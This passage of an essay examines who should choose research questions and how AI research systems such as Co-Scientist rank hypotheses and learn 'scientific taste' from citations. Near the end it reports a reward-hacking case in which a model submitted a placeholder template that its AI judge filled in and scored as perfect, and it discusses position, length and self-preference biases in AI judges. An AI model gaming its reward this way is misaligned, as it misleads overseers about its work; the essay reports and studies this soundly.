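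He also thought that nobody could predict the uses of basic research. When asked on a BBC radio programme in January 1945, neither he nor Bertrand Russell could think of any practical use for the theory of relativity, though the first atomic bombs exploded that summer.

Vannevar Bush, an engineer who had run American military research during the war, made a similar case to the president in *Science, the Endless Frontier* (1945). He wanted the government to pay for basic research and let scientists follow their curiosity. He expected cures, jobs and weapons to result, though nobody could predict which projects would produce them. His wartime office, by contrast, had picked urgent problems, such as better radar and the mass production of penicillin, and paid laboratories to solve them.

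Later mission agencies followed the wartime pattern, with mixed results. NASA put people on the Moon in 1969, eight years after President Kennedy set the goal. In 1971 Congress passed the National Cancer Act, and some of its supporters hoped for a cure within a few years. Rocket engineers in 1961 already understood the physics they needed, but cancer researchers in 1971 did not yet know which genes drive the disease.

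Polanyi and Bernal were largely talking about different kinds of knowledge. Polanyi argued that researchers know which small questions look promising this month, and that no central office could collect this knowledge before it went out of date. Bernal argued that researchers may not know what people outside the laboratory need. In terms of Kitcher's significance graphs, Polanyi was concerned with the arrows and Bernal with the source questions. The jigsaw comparison leaves out the source questions, because the people solving the puzzle have already agreed to complete it. A funder could accept the comparison and still question the choice of puzzle.

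The relativity story is a better argument against Bernal. If experts can't trace the arrows far ahead, naming a source question gives researchers little guidance. Experts could trace them for the Moon landing but not for cancer, so a funder has reason to direct research closely in cases like the Moon landing and to let researchers choose their own problems in cases like cancer.

### Patience, money and changes of topic

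*Incentives and Creativity* (Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Manso, 2011) provides some evidence on how biomedical scientists respond to different kinds of funding. It studies scientists whom the Howard Hughes Medical Institute, a large American charity, appointed in the mid-1990s. The institute supports people instead of projects, gives them several years, lets them change direction and tolerates early failure. The National Institutes of Health (NIH) reviews its grants more often, expects a detailed plan and is less tolerant of failure.

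The researchers compared the Howard Hughes scientists with winners of early-career prizes who relied on ordinary NIH grants. They gave more weight to prizewinners whose earlier records resembled those of the Howard Hughes group, and looked at how each group's work changed over time. They estimated that a Howard Hughes appointment raised the number of papers a scientist published by 39 percent, and the number that ranked among the most cited 1 percent by 96 percent. The Howard Hughes scientists also published 35 percent more papers that were cited less than their least cited paper from before the appointment, which suggests they were taking bigger risks.

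This is good evidence for patient funding, but it doesn't test whether funders or researchers should choose the problems, because both groups mostly proposed their own research. A mission agency could also give researchers several years and forgive early failures. The Howard Hughes scientists also received generous funding, and the institute may have spotted promise that didn't show in their records. Citations measure how useful other scientists found the work, so the results can't show whether the questions mattered to anyone outside science.

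Mission-directed funding depends on persuading scientists to work on the funder's problem. In *The Elasticity of Science*, Myers (2020) measured how hard this is by studying how scientists responded to 453 NIH calls for applications on particular topics from 2006 to 2009. Scientists cared about the money, but far more about whether the topic was close to their earlier work. According to the American Economic Association's *Nudging science in new directions* (2020), being in the top 1 percent for similarity had about 100 times the effect of being at the 80th percentile.

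In an earlier abstract, quoted in Marginal Revolution's *The elasticity of science* (2018), Myers estimates that the NIH would have to offer a scientist four times as much money, or an extra $1 million a year, to change topic by one standard deviation, which he calls a qualitatively small difference. In the published abstract, he suggests that the targeted calls attracted more productive scientists, and that this may more than make up for the extra cost.

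Even the NIH's ordinary grants are only partly investigator-initiated. Myers explains that panels of scientists in a field judge the applications, which then compete for money within an institute such as the National Cancer Institute. Researchers choose the project, but someone else has already decided roughly how much to spend on cancer.

AI systems have almost none of these switching costs. A language model can work on wetlands in the morning and enzymes in the afternoon for the same price. A health ministry that wants to redirect a hundred virologists has to pay them, wait for them to learn a new field, and listen to their objections. This slows the ministry down, but the objections also give it a chance to find out that the plan won't work. Whoever instructs AI systems can redirect the whole effort in an afternoon and may hear no objections.

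### Three ways to instruct an AI system

The tightest instruction gives an AI system a fixed problem and a test of success. A funder could ask, for example, for a compound that kills the malaria parasite at a certain dose without harming human cells. People must judge beforehand whether the problem is worth solving and whether the test measures what they want. A compound could pass this test and still be useless in a village clinic because it costs too much or spoils in the heat. The funder might notice this only after the system has done exactly what it was told and the money has been spent.

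A looser instruction gives the system a broad mission and sets dates for people to review its progress. The funder might ask it to find ways to reduce deaths from malaria in one region and to report every three months. The system can then move from drugs to mosquito nets to housing. At each review, people have to judge whether the latest plan still serves the mission and whether the system was right to abandon the earlier ones. They can do this only if the report describes the abandoned plans and [reviewers have enough time](#) to read it.

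The system has to rank hypotheses under all three kinds of instruction, but it chooses the problem only under an open mandate. Even then, people decide how much to spend, which model to use and how to word the request, and they must judge afterwards whether the results were worth having. The three kinds correspond roughly to levels 3, 4 and 5 on King's scale of autonomy.

### Five runs that chose their own questions

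In *Letting AI Formulate the Research Question*, Fujimura (2026) gave a research agent a nearly open mandate. The agent, running on GPT-6.1 Sol, chose its own question in five separate runs, and Fujimura reported all five. Fujimura named no field or topic in the instructions but hinted at societal problems that the agent could study with open data.

The agent had to list at least six technologies that had become possible since about 2024, look for people outside computer science whose decisions these technologies could improve, and write at least twelve questions. It discarded questions that failed certain checks, such as whether public records could confirm an AI model's judgments. It scored the questions from 1 to 5 on several qualities and chose mainly by their total score for impact, novelty, non-obviousness, generality and unpredictability. A second model criticised the top five questions,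 and a third reran the finished analysis before the agent revised its paper.

Each of the five runs produced a paper without research advice from a person. The agent considered 77 questions in nine fields, from disasters to cultural heritage, but the five it chose were much more alike. One was about American tree cover, two were about American wetlands and one was about Swiss crops. All four used satellite embeddings, which are lists of numbers that an AI model computes to summarise a year of satellite observations of each patch of land. The fifth was about how much can be learned from published weather forecasts about the chance that several places will be too hot at the same time.

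No run had access to the others, so copying doesn't explain the convergence. Fujimura attributes it partly to the procedure, which required a recent technology, outputs that anyone could use and public records to check them against. Few resources meet all these conditions. Satellite embeddings do, and governments publish maps of land and wetlands to compare them with. In the last run, the question with the second-highest score was whether software for separating sounds preserves faint bird calls. The agent dropped it because it couldn't get access to the software. The model's tendencies may also have contributed, but Fujimura used the same research model in all five runs and so can't separate the two causes.

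The agent therefore studied wetlands that the American government had already mapped. A country without such a map might gain more from the research, but the agent would probably have rejected its wetlands under the same procedure because they lacked public records. Requiring public records is sensible for getting a paper finished but is a poor way to judge which wetlands matter.

Fujimura's 13 development runs suggest that the wording of the instructions strongly affects what the agent chooses to study. When the instructions set the field as computer science, the agent mostly studied computer systems and AI tools. In one run, 7 of its 15 candidate questions concerned compression, storage and similar topics, apparently because the agent took its ideas from the limits it was working under. Fujimura then removed the field and added a sentence suggesting societal problems, and 14 of the next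 15 candidates were about society. Other parts of the instructions changed at the same time, so the added sentence may not explain the whole shift. The choice of model also mattered. Given similar instructions in Japanese, Claude Opus 5.5 proposed 15 candidates, 14 of which used Japanese institutions and data, while GPT-6.1 Sol proposed none that did.

In every run, the second model's criticism improved how the agent tested its question but never changed which question it chose. The rules made this likely, since the agent could not base a decision on the critic's rankings or new topics. AI reviewers from two other companies rated the papers at or near workshop standard and gave them low marks for novelty and generality. In 19 of 20 reviews, they judged the main answer partly predictable from the study's design. Fujimura concludes that research agents most need to improve at choosing questions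 that matter.

### Many copies of one model

In Polanyi's republic of science, researchers follow their own ideas and the best results spread. They need one another because each knows or notices something that the others don't. Copies of one AI model start with the same training and largely the same inclinations, so a large number of them working this way would have less of this variety to draw on.

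Suppose any one researcher has a 2 percent chance of taking up a promising but unfashionable topic. If a hundred researchers decide independently, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰, or about 87 percent. If a hundred copies of a model always decide alike, the chance is still 2 percent. For real copies, the chance is somewhere in between, since their answers vary from run to run.

Adding copies also improves a judgment less than one might expect. If the errors of any two copies have a correlation of 0.5, the average rating from a hundred copies is about as accurate as the average from two independent judges. Jeannot (2026), in *The Industrialization of Research*, worries about a similar problem in automated laboratories, where one model may propose the hypothesis, analyse the data and check the result, so that a bias introduced at the first step gets no independent check. He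 contrasts this with human researchers, whose errors he calls largely uncorrelated. This overstates their independence, because they read the same journals and compete for the same grants. Botanists, for example, missed the importance of Mendel's experiments for more than thirty years.

Fujimura's runs also lacked the mutual awareness that Polanyi thought essential. An organiser could easily supply it by showing each run what the others had chosen and telling it to look elsewhere. The topics would spread out, but the organiser would have decided how they did so, which is closer to Bernal's planning than to Polanyi's republic. It would help more to use several different models or to give each copy information the others lack, such as one laboratory's failed experiments.

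AI also weakens Polanyi's case against planning. He argued that no central authority could gather what scattered scientists know, but a model can read far more of the published literature than any committee can. It can't read what a technician has noticed but never written down. The more of this unwritten knowledge is needed to choose a good next step, the more of Polanyi's argument still holds. The amount needed probably differs between mathematics and field biology.

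### Does AI narrow the range of topics?

Scientists who use AI may also drift towards subjects with plenty of data. The largest study of this is *Artificial intelligence tools expand scientists’ impact but contract science’s focus* (Nature, 2026), in which Hao, Xu and colleagues analysed 41.3 million papers in six natural sciences from 1980 to 2025. They used a language model to identify about 311,000 that had applied AI. Scientists who used AI published about three times as many papers as those who didn't and received nearly five times as many citations.

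To measure the range of topics, the researchers converted each paper's title and abstract into a point in a space of 768 dimensions, where papers on similar subjects lie close together. They then took batches of papers and measured the distance from the centre of each batch to the paper furthest from it. For papers that used AI, the typical distance was 4.63 percent shorter. The difference appeared in all six sciences and in more than 70 percent of over 200 subfields. Papers that cited the same AI paper were also 22 percent less likely to cite one another, so researchers seemed to be gathering around popular results without building on each other's work.

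Hao and colleagues examined why AI spread more in some topics than in others. Funding priorities and a topic's earlier impact made almost no difference, while the availability of data seemed to matter a great deal. They warn that questions about the origins of natural phenomena could be left behind because data on them are scarce.

The 4.63 percent figure compares the range of papers that used AI with that of papers that didn't, so it doesn't show that science as a whole has shrunk by that much. AI papers made up only 0.75 percent of the total. The range of science would shrink only if AI projects replaced more unusual ones, not if researchers wrote AI papers in addition to their other work. The researchers also acknowledge that they can't fully establish cause and effect, and most of their data cover older machine learning, not agents that choose their own questions.

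More encouragingly, *Does Artificial Intelligence Advance Science?* (2026) associates AI use with greater novelty as well as more citations, though the effect depends on how researchers use it. This is compatible with the narrowing, since each paper can contain something new while the papers as a group stay close to familiar subjects.

AlphaFold is a clearer case of AI broadening research. In July 2021, the Google DeepMind system gave biologists predicted structures for hundreds of thousands of proteins. Hill and Stein (2026), in *How Artificial Intelligence Shapes Science*, found that basic research on proteins with no previously known structure then rose by 15 to 40 percent, relative to research on proteins that already had one. They have so far found no sign of a similar rise in early drug development.

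Both findings fit the idea that researchers study what they have data on. AI research clusters on familiar subjects when the data cover them, and biologists start to study neglected proteins when somebody produces data on them. Funders could therefore influence what AI systems investigate by paying for data on neglected questions, without telling the systems what to ask. For example, mapping the wetlands of a country that has no wetland inventory might do more to get an AI system to study them than telling it that wetlands are important.

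### The Genesis Mission

The American government has chosen to direct research on a very large scale. President Trump launched the Genesis Mission by executive order in November 2025. The Department of Energy is to connect supercomputers, AI systems and quantum technologies across its 17 national laboratories, and AI agents are to propose hypotheses, design experiments and interpret the results. Jeannot reports that the government wants the mission to double scientific productivity within ten years and preserve American technological leadership, particularly over China. Its subjects include energy, materials, biotechnology, nuclear security and quantum computing.

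The goal of doubling productivity leaves open which questions deserve the extra effort. Under the order, those questions come from a list of at least twenty national challenges, which the department must update every year, partly to keep it in line with the administration's research priorities. The mission is therefore broad, with regular reviews by people who answer to the president.

Jeannot objects that such a programme builds in the interests and blind spots of the few people who designed it. His main example is climate science, which is missing from its priorities. He thinks the omission is deliberate, since the administration has downgraded climate research and withdrawn from international commitments. He also fears that the effect will outlast the administration, because questions outside the programme will become slower to study and harder to fund. He points out that nobody planned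 discoveries such as penicillin.

An elected government is entitled to set priorities for public money, and every mission has left something out. But the people climate change will affect most include foreigners and future generations, who can't vote in American elections. Kitcher's deliberators would represent them, and would be unlikely to want the most powerful research programme in the world to ignore the subject unless somebody else was studying it properly. Well-ordered science concerns the whole research agenda, so the omission matters most if other funders don't make up for it.

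In the United States, they may find that difficult. In September 2025, the White House told all federal agencies to give the highest priority to AI, quantum science, nuclear energy, biotechnology, national security technologies and space, according to the Council of Graduate Schools' summary, *Presidents FY 2027 Budget Request* (2026). Aiken, Batalis and Tananbaum observe in *Charting a Course for AI in Science* that money is flowing to AI-driven research while funding for other research is under threat.

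Jeannot is right to fear lasting effects from some parts of the programme, but probably wrong about others. The same supercomputers can simulate a fusion reactor or the climate, and a later administration could give the agents new instructions far more easily than it could persuade thousands of physicists to change fields. Specialised laboratories and the data they produce are much harder to redirect. If the mission spends ten years collecting data on materials and almost none on the climate, an AI system later given an open mandate will find many more questions it can answer about materials than about the climate.

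## How do AI research systems rank hypotheses, and by whose standard?

An AI research system can propose far more hypotheses than any laboratory could test, so they have to be ranked. Google's Co-Scientist, which is built on the company's Gemini models, ranks its hypotheses in a tournament, which Gottweis, Weng and colleagues (2025) explain in *Accelerating scientific discovery with Co-Scientist*. Their research appeared as a preprint in February 2025, and Nature published a later version in May 2026.

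### From a goal to a shortlist

A scientist gives Co-Scientist a research goal, which can be a single sentence or come with hundreds of papers. Co-Scientist turns it into a short plan that lists the scientist's preferences, the qualities a good hypothesis should have, and any constraints. In one example, the goal concerned amyotrophic lateral sclerosis (ALS), a fatal disease of the nerve cells that control muscles. The scientist asked for a novel hypothesis about how a chemical change in the pores of the cell nucleus causes the disease, and for a feasible experiment to test it. The plan listed novelty and feasibility as the qualities to look for.

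Several "agents", which are copies of Gemini with different instructions, then do the work:

1. One agent searches the literature and writes hypotheses, sometimes by simulating a discussion among experts.
2. Another reviews them. It quickly discards any that look flawed, unoriginal or unsafe, then searches the literature for evidence about the rest and checks their assumptions one by one.
3. A ranking agent compares the hypotheses in pairs and picks a winner each time. For highly rated hypotheses, it first simulates a debate among experts, usually lasting three to five turns.
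4. A further agent writes new hypotheses by combining the best ones, simplifying them or making them easier to test. The originals stay in the tournament, and the new versions have to compete with them.
5. The last agent summarises the most common criticisms and adds them to the other agents' instructions for the next round. When the tournament ends, it also writes an overview of the top hypotheses.

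The scientist receives a ranked list with this overview. She can also step in earlier to change the goal, criticise a hypothesis or add one of her own. In a study of leukaemia drugs, an expert spent less than an hour writing the goal and about three hours choosing from the results. Nature Asia reports that both Google's team and the makers of Robin, a similar system described in Nature on the same day, say a scientist would always be involved.

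### Who writes the criteria?

Google's researchers wrote the default criteria, which are that a hypothesis should fit the goal and be plausible, novel, testable and safe. Scientists can add their own. None of the defaults covers how much a hypothesis would matter if true. This omission is partly reasonable, because the scientist has already chosen the goal, and any hypothesis that serves an important goal is somewhat important for that reason. But two hypotheses can serve the same goal and differ greatly in how much they would help.

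The instructions for the simulated debates go further than the default criteria. They tell Gemini to consider whether each hypothesis is detailed, original and likely to be correct, as well as its "utility and practical applicability" and how desirable it would be to pursue. They don't specify who should find it useful. If one hypothesis about ALS might lead to an early test and another to a treatment, Gemini would have to decide which was more useful.

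The same instructions tell Gemini to choose as if only one of the two hypotheses could go ahead. In a debate about ALS that Gottweis and colleagues give as an example, one hypothesis was that a protein gets stuck at the pores of the nucleus, and the other was that a stress response in the cells, which most researchers regard as a reaction to the disease, sets it off. One simulated expert called the second hypothesis "high-risk, high-reward" and preferred the first because they could choose only one, and the first hypothesis won the debate.

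A laboratory can often test several hypotheses, though, and then caution may be a mistake. Suppose a safe hypothesis has a 40 percent chance of being right and a long shot has a 5 percent chance. If there is money for only one test, the safe hypothesis looks much better. But ten independent long shots also have a 40 percent chance of including at least one that is right (1 − 0.95¹⁰), and that one might be worth far more. In the example, the caution came from a sentence that Google's researchers had written for every debate, not from the scientist's request.

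Co-Scientist also writes some of its own criteria. After the reviews of the ALS hypotheses, its feedback agent noted that some were too simple for a complicated disease and others too complex to test. It advised that future proposals should, when in doubt, favour what researchers could test within a reasonable time and budget. This is good advice for a small laboratory, but a well-funded institute might want the hypotheses it discourages.

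### Elo ratings

The ranking agent keeps score with Elo ratings, which the physicist Arpad Elo devised for chess players. Every new hypothesis starts at 1200. If hypothesis A has the rating R_A and hypothesis B has the rating R_B, the expected chance that A wins is:

E = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A) / 400))

If A is rated 1400 and B is rated 1200, the exponent is −0.5 and E is about 0.76, so Gemini should rank A above B in about 76 percent of comparisons.

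After each comparison, A's rating changes by K × (result − E), where the result is 1 for a win and 0 for a loss. The update factor, K, determines how fast ratings move. With a K of 32, a common choice in chess, A gains about 8 points if it wins and loses about 24 if it loses. B's rating moves by the same amount in the opposite direction. An unexpected result therefore changes the ratings more than an expected one.

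*EvoScientist* (2026) presents another multi-agent research system that ranks its ideas this way, judging them on novelty, feasibility, relevance and clarity. Its designers chose Elo because it can produce a stable ranking from unreliable judgments, and because the judge only has to compare two ideas at a time. A model may be able to pick the better of two ideas even if its score for a single idea varies between 6 and 7.

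The rating records only the judge's preferences, so the 76 percent is the chance that Gemini will prefer A to B, not the chance that A is true or important. Even if every hypothesis in a tournament were false, one would still rank first. Ratings from separate tournaments can't be compared, because only differences within a tournament are meaningful. A hypothesis about ALS rated 1400 isn't necessarily more important than one about malaria rated 1300.

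### Do the ratings predict anything else?

Across 203 research goals, Gottweis and colleagues found that the hypotheses Co-Scientist produced later in a run had higher ratings than the earlier ones. This is weak evidence that the hypotheses improved, because the system revises them in response to Gemini's criticisms and Gemini then judges the revisions. The later hypotheses may get higher ratings from Gemini without seeming any better to another judge.

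A better test used GPQA, a set of difficult multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry. Answers with higher ratings were more often correct, and the top-rated answers were correct 78.4 percent of the time. The ratings are therefore some evidence of truth, at least for questions whose answers are already known.

The reviews that the ranking agent reads are less impressive. On GPQA, their scores would rank a random correct answer above a random incorrect one about 63 to 65 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing. In a harder test, where Co-Scientist tried to rediscover hypotheses from recent biology papers, the figure was 52 percent, rising to 60 percent when the reviewer had the feedback agent's advice.

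Judging novelty depends heavily on searching the literature. When the reviewer assessed 200 already published ideas, it gave them an average novelty score of 6.14 out of 10 without a web search and 2.38 with one.

Seven biomedical experts supplied difficult problems from their own fields. For 11 of these problems, they ranked the answers of Co-Scientist and three other AI models without knowing which was which. Co-Scientist had the best average rank, 2.36 on a scale from 1 (best) to 4, but its lead was small, since four equally good systems would each average 2.5. The experts also gave its answers 3.64 out of 5 for novelty and 3.09, close to the middle of the scale, for impact. The impact rating was the most direct test of significance, since it covered whether answers addressed significant open questions and had the potential to advance understanding or lead to applications.

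Nine cancer doctors were more enthusiastic about 78 of its proposals for using existing drugs against new cancers. They gave the proposals consistently high marks, including for meeting unmet medical needs, but another expert had already removed the implausible ones.

### Laboratory tests

For the laboratory tests, oncologists chose five of Co-Scientist's 30 top-ranked drugs to try on cells from acute myeloid leukaemia, an aggressive blood cancer. Three inhibited the cells and two had little or no effect. Gottweis and colleagues then asked the system for drugs that nobody had tried against this leukaemia, even in early laboratory work. Experts picked three, and one, KIRA6, was effective against some of the cells.

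Co-Scientist was wrong about which cells the drug KIRA6 would affect most. It had predicted that KIRA6 would work especially well on cells with a particular mutation, and had named a leukaemia cell line that carries it. Inhibiting those cells by half took a concentration of 1,750 nanomolar, while the non-leukaemic control cells needed only 180. The drug worked best on a different leukaemia cell line, at 10 nanomolar, so it may still be worth studying.

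In a study of liver scarring, experts selected three of Co-Scientist's top-ranked targets, and drugs aimed at two of them reduced scarring in miniature livers grown from human cells. In another study, its top-ranked hypothesis about how certain pieces of DNA spread between species of bacteria matched a discovery that a research group had made but not yet published. This is only one case, but it is the best evidence for the ranking itself, because the group already knew which hypothesis should come first.

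The drug tests can't show whether the ranking helped, because nobody tested the low-ranked drugs. Perhaps three out of five drugs from the middle of the list would have worked too. The oncologists may also deserve some of the credit, since they chose the five. *Embodied AI for Scientific Discovery* (2026), a survey of AI systems that carry out experiments, treats the results as evidence for the hypotheses tested, not as proof that the drugs would help patients. To test the ranking, a laboratory would have to include some lower-ranked hypotheses without telling the experimenters which they were.

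Google has since connected Co-Scientist to laboratory equipment. In *Accelerating Scientific Research with Gemini in the Real-World*, Schmidgall and colleagues (2026) used it to design a safer way of making MXenes, a family of very thin materials, in a semi-automated reactor. The product shared key structural features with MXenes. If later rankings incorporate such results, they will depend less on Gemini's evaluations.

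### Biases of AI judges

The order of two texts may influence how a language model compares them. Gottweis and colleagues had Gemini compare the same hypotheses in both orders, in 2,000 matches for each of two versions of the model. With a simple prompt, the older version tended to favour whichever hypothesis came second. Simulating a debate almost eliminated this bias. But Co-Scientist uses debates only for its top-ranked hypotheses and quicker comparisons for the rest, so the order could still affect which hypotheses rank high enough to be debated.

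Studies of other tasks have found that language models often rate longer answers higher. Co-Scientist seems vulnerable to this bias, because its judge is prompted to reward detail and its revisions tend to add more. Some of the extra detail is useful, such as a list of control experiments. Google could test for the bias by entering a short and a padded version of the same hypothesis.

Models also tend to favour their own writing. This bias would not have favoured any hypothesis in a tournament where Gemini wrote them all. But Gottweis and colleagues also entered the experts' best guesses and answers from other companies' models, and Co-Scientist eventually got higher ratings than all of them. They then used two Gemini models and two OpenAI models to rank Co-Scientist's answers against those of three other AI models. All four judges preferred Co-Scientist's answers, so favouritism by Gemini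 can't fully explain Co-Scientist's lead over the other models. This check did not include the experts' guesses, so favouritism may still have helped Co-Scientist beat the experts.

### Past breakthroughs and future questions

So far the AI judges have compared answers to a question that a person chose. In *HybridQuestion*, Zhao, Xu and colleagues (2026) asked AI systems to help choose the questions. The aim was to identify the ten most important scientific breakthroughs of 2025 and the ten most important questions for 2026, in five fields from physics to economics. Six language models, three American and three Chinese, proposed 600 candidates for each list in each field and voted to reduce them to 100.

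People then joined the voting. In the first round, 30 graduate students and 70 AI voters cut the 100 candidates to 30, with every vote counting equally. In the second round, ten professors and 30 AI voters chose among those 30. Each professor's vote counted seven times as much as an AI vote, so the professors had 70 percent of the voting power. All the AI voters ran on GPT-5 and were instructed to act as students or professors with particular specialities.

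Zhao and colleagues used the Jensen–Shannon distance to measure how differently people and AI voted on candidates in the field of AI. The distance is 0 if two groups spread their votes identically, and rises as their votes differ more.

| | Students and AI voters | Professors and AI voters |
|---|---|---|
| Breakthroughs of 2025 | 0.394 | 0.209 |
| Questions for 2026 | 0.370 | 0.352 |

The professors and the AI voters agreed much more about past breakthroughs than about future questions, while the students and the AI voters agreed slightly less about breakthroughs. Zhao and colleagues suggest that breakthroughs are easier to agree on because their results can be checked. Breakthroughs also have reputations, which a model can repeat without assessing the work's importance.

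The clearest disagreement was over how to build common standards for testing whether AI systems are reliable in the real world. Seven of the ten professors voted for this question, but none of the 30 AI voters did. Zhao and colleagues think people gave more weight to practical needs and the AI voters to theoretical capabilities. One question is weak evidence for this, and the 30 AI voters were one model playing 30 roles. The distance of 0.352 is also hard to interpret without knowing how much two groups of ten professors would have disagreed with each other.

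The professors got most of the voting power only after the language models had proposed every candidate and the AI voters had outnumbered the students by more than two to one. A question that only people cared about could therefore have never reached the professors.

### Predicting success and judging importance

Some of Co-Scientist's work is predicting or judging matters of fact, such as whether a drug will kill a cell, whether an experiment is feasible, or whether somebody has already published an idea. A laboratory test or a literature search can show that its answers are wrong. A scientist who relies on these answers is trusting the system's knowledge, much as Kitcher's deliberators trust their experts.

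How much each of these qualities should count is a value judgment. Co-Scientist favours novelty by default, which counts against repeating a doubtful experiment, even though a repeat might help patients more than another new idea. Two scientists could agree on every prediction and still disagree about which hypothesis to pursue, as Anna and Ben did about the syphilis and embryo projects. When Gemini picks a winner, it combines the predictions with a judgment about their value, and the rating doesn't show how much each contributed. A scientist who works down the ranked list has therefore delegated some judgments of significance to the system, unless she told it how to make these trade-offs.

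A system can separate scoring proposals from weighting the criteria. *Learning Individual Scientific Taste with Privileged Hindsight Distillation* (Fan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes one that first scores each proposal on six criteria, including novelty and generality, with the same scores for everyone. It then learns how much a particular researcher cares about each criterion from 15 choices between pairs of proposals. If one proposal scores two points higher for novelty and another two points higher for generality, a researcher who gives novelty more weight will prefer the first, and one who gives generality more weight the second. The quantum algorithms researchers in the study sometimes had opposite preferences about the same pair.

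This leaves more of the weighing to the researcher, but one of the six criteria is importance. The system gives each proposal the same importance score for every user, and it was trained to do so using evidence of how the research later turned out. If Kitcher is right, no such score can be correct for everyone, because a question is important only in relation to somebody's interests. It would be better to score facts that bear on importance, such as how many people have a disease or which other problems a result would help to solve, and let people decide how much those facts matter. Even then, the system would learn only the preferences of the researcher who made the 15 choices. If she studies ALS, people who have the disease might have chosen differently.

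## Can a system with no interests of its own judge what matters to people?

People often judge how important a question is without caring about the answer themselves. A grant officer who has never felt curious about galaxies, for example, may still run a foundation's astronomy programme well. So even if a question is important only in relation to somebody's interests, an AI system that cares about nothing might be able to judge its importance.

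Someone who runs an astronomy fund but doesn't care about astronomy could still choose which proposals to support. After a few years, she could predict which ones will excite astronomers and fund those. Or she could apply a standard. If the founder's will asks for research on how galaxies form, she can work out which proposals bear on that, with help from experts. Either way, she wouldn't mind if nobody ever found the answer.

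Predicting what scientists will value can lead to a different decision than applying a standard. Suppose a funding officer must follow a will that leaves money for research on how galaxies form. Astronomers may be thrilled by a new camera that would reveal nothing about this. The officer would fund the camera if she went by their reaction, but not if she followed the will. Her prediction is right if it matches what astronomers go on to think, while her application of the will is right if it follows from the will, even if most astronomers would have decided otherwise.

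McBride (2017), in *Detached Statements*, quotes an example from the legal philosopher Joseph Raz. An Orthodox Jew asks a Catholic friend, who is an expert in rabbinical law, what he should do. Both know that the friend's answer describes what Orthodox Judaism requires, not what the friend believes. The friend's advice may well be better than that of a devout neighbour who knows less law.

The Catholic friend can consult texts and centuries of commentary, but no such code sets out what people find worth knowing. AI researchers have therefore mostly trained models on records of what people valued in the past. The models' predictions depend heavily on whose valuations the records contain.

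### Learning taste from citations

Tong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *AI Can Learn Scientific Taste*, used citations. They define scientific taste as the ability to judge and propose ideas with the potential for long-term impact. The potential impact of a paper p is the total number of citations it can expect:

I(p) = E[c₁(p)] + E[c₂(p)] + E[c₃(p)] + …

Here c₁(p) is the number of new citations in the first year after publication, c₂(p) is the number in the second year, and so on, and E is the expected value. Nobody can count citations over an endless future, so in practice they used the citations papers had already received.

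Tong and colleagues made 720,341 pairs of papers from 2.1 million preprints published up to 2024. The papers in each pair came from the same field and about the same time, but one had significantly more citations. They trained language models, which they call Scientific Judge, to pick the more cited paper from the titles, abstracts and dates. A model wrote out its reasoning and chose a paper, and it received a reward of 1 if it was right and 0 if it was wrong.

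They tested it on 1,000 other pairs and on 904 pairs of papers from 2025, after the training data ended. Each model was given every pair in both orders and had to be right both times, so random guessing would score about 25 percent. The table shows the percentage of pairs that each of two sizes of Qwen3 got right.

| Model | Main test | Papers from 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Smaller model before training | 58.1 | 64.7 |
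| Smaller model after training | 77.3 | 80.9 |
| Larger model before training | 69.7 | 71.7 |
| Larger model after training | 82.7 | 83.1 |

OpenAI's GPT-5.4 scored 81.6 percent on the main test without this training. A difference of about one point on 1,000 pairs means little, so the general model had apparently already learned most of what predicts citations.

The models' training also carried over to other tests. When Tong and colleagues trained the larger model only on computer science, its accuracy across all fields still rose from 69.7 to 76.4 percent. The version trained on every field predicted which of two conference papers had received better reviews 88.5 percent of the time. Training also raised accuracy by 8 to 12 points when both papers were linked to the same academic or were about closely related topics, so it had taught the models more than which topics are popular.

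Tong and colleagues then used the smaller judge to train a second model, Scientific Thinker, which reads a highly cited paper and proposes a follow-up. During training, it wrote several ideas for each paper, the judge compared every pair, and each idea's reward was the share of comparisons it won. A panel of three AI models then preferred the larger Thinker's ideas to those of its untrained version for 81.5 percent of 200 papers, and for 83 percent of 200 later ones. But a Thinker trained with an untrained judge won 73 percent of the time on the first set, so the judge's training on citations explains only part of the improvement. No person rated these ideas or carried them out, a limitation that Tong and colleagues acknowledge.

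### What citations leave out

Tong and colleagues appeal to David Hume's argument that a standard of taste can emerge from the joint verdict of qualified judges, and they treat citations as such a verdict. But only people who write papers can cite them, so a researcher who publishes forty papers a year can influence the verdict a great deal, while someone who has malaria and writes no papers can't influence it at all. In Kitcher's terms, citations record the preferences of one profession, and nobody has asked its members to consider what anyone else needs.

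Citations also show how useful a paper was to later papers, but they don't show whether any of that research began with something people need or are curious about. If a large field grew up around counting the letter "e" in libraries, its most cited paper might be about correcting scanner errors, and a well-trained judge would predict this correctly.

Pairing papers from the same field was a sensible precaution, because some fields cite far more than others. But it meant the judge never compared a paper on malaria with one on cosmology, so it learned nothing about how to divide money between the two fields.

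According to *MIRAI* (2026), which presents another system for predicting impact, critics have also long said that citation counts are biased, easy to manipulate and unfair to recent work and young researchers. Mendel's pea experiments would score well under Tong and colleagues' formula, which includes every citation since 1900, but by the counts available in 1890 they would have ranked below many botanical studies that are now forgotten.

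### When a measure becomes a target

According to Goodhart's law, a measure can stop being a good measure once people make it a target. Suppose a paper's citations depend equally on its importance and on how fashionable its topic is, and that these vary independently and to the same extent. If a funder picks the most cited of a thousand papers, half of its lead over a typical paper will, on average, be due to fashion. It will still probably be more important than most of the others.

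The danger is greater when a system learns to write proposals that score well. It can raise its scores by choosing either important topics or fashionable ones, and fashionable ones are usually easier to find.

*Debate as Reward* (2026) describes an extreme case. An AI model that was learning to generate research ideas began to submit a template with a placeholder where the idea should have been. The AI judge, which had the abstract of a real paper for comparison, filled in the missing idea itself, found that it matched the abstract, and gave full marks. The average reward stayed near zero for six rounds of training and was close to the maximum by the eleventh. The researchers discovered the problem by reading some of the top-scoring answers and changed the judge.

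*HindSight* (2026) checks AI-generated ideas against papers published later. AI judges tended to reward ambitious, broadly stated ideas, which rarely matched later research. Training a system to score well with such judges could therefore produce ideas that sound impressive but are empty. Checking ideas against later papers also has a drawback, because an idea that opened an entirely new direction would match none of them.

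*SciImpact* (2026) warns that if funders or employers relied on predictions of impact, researchers might choose their topics and wording to suit the model. Funders may still be tempted to use such predictions. *Preventing the Collapse of Peer Review Requires Verification-First AI* (2026), citing earlier work, says that institutions come to rely on formal indicators because they are easy to read and to defend when someone demands an explanation.

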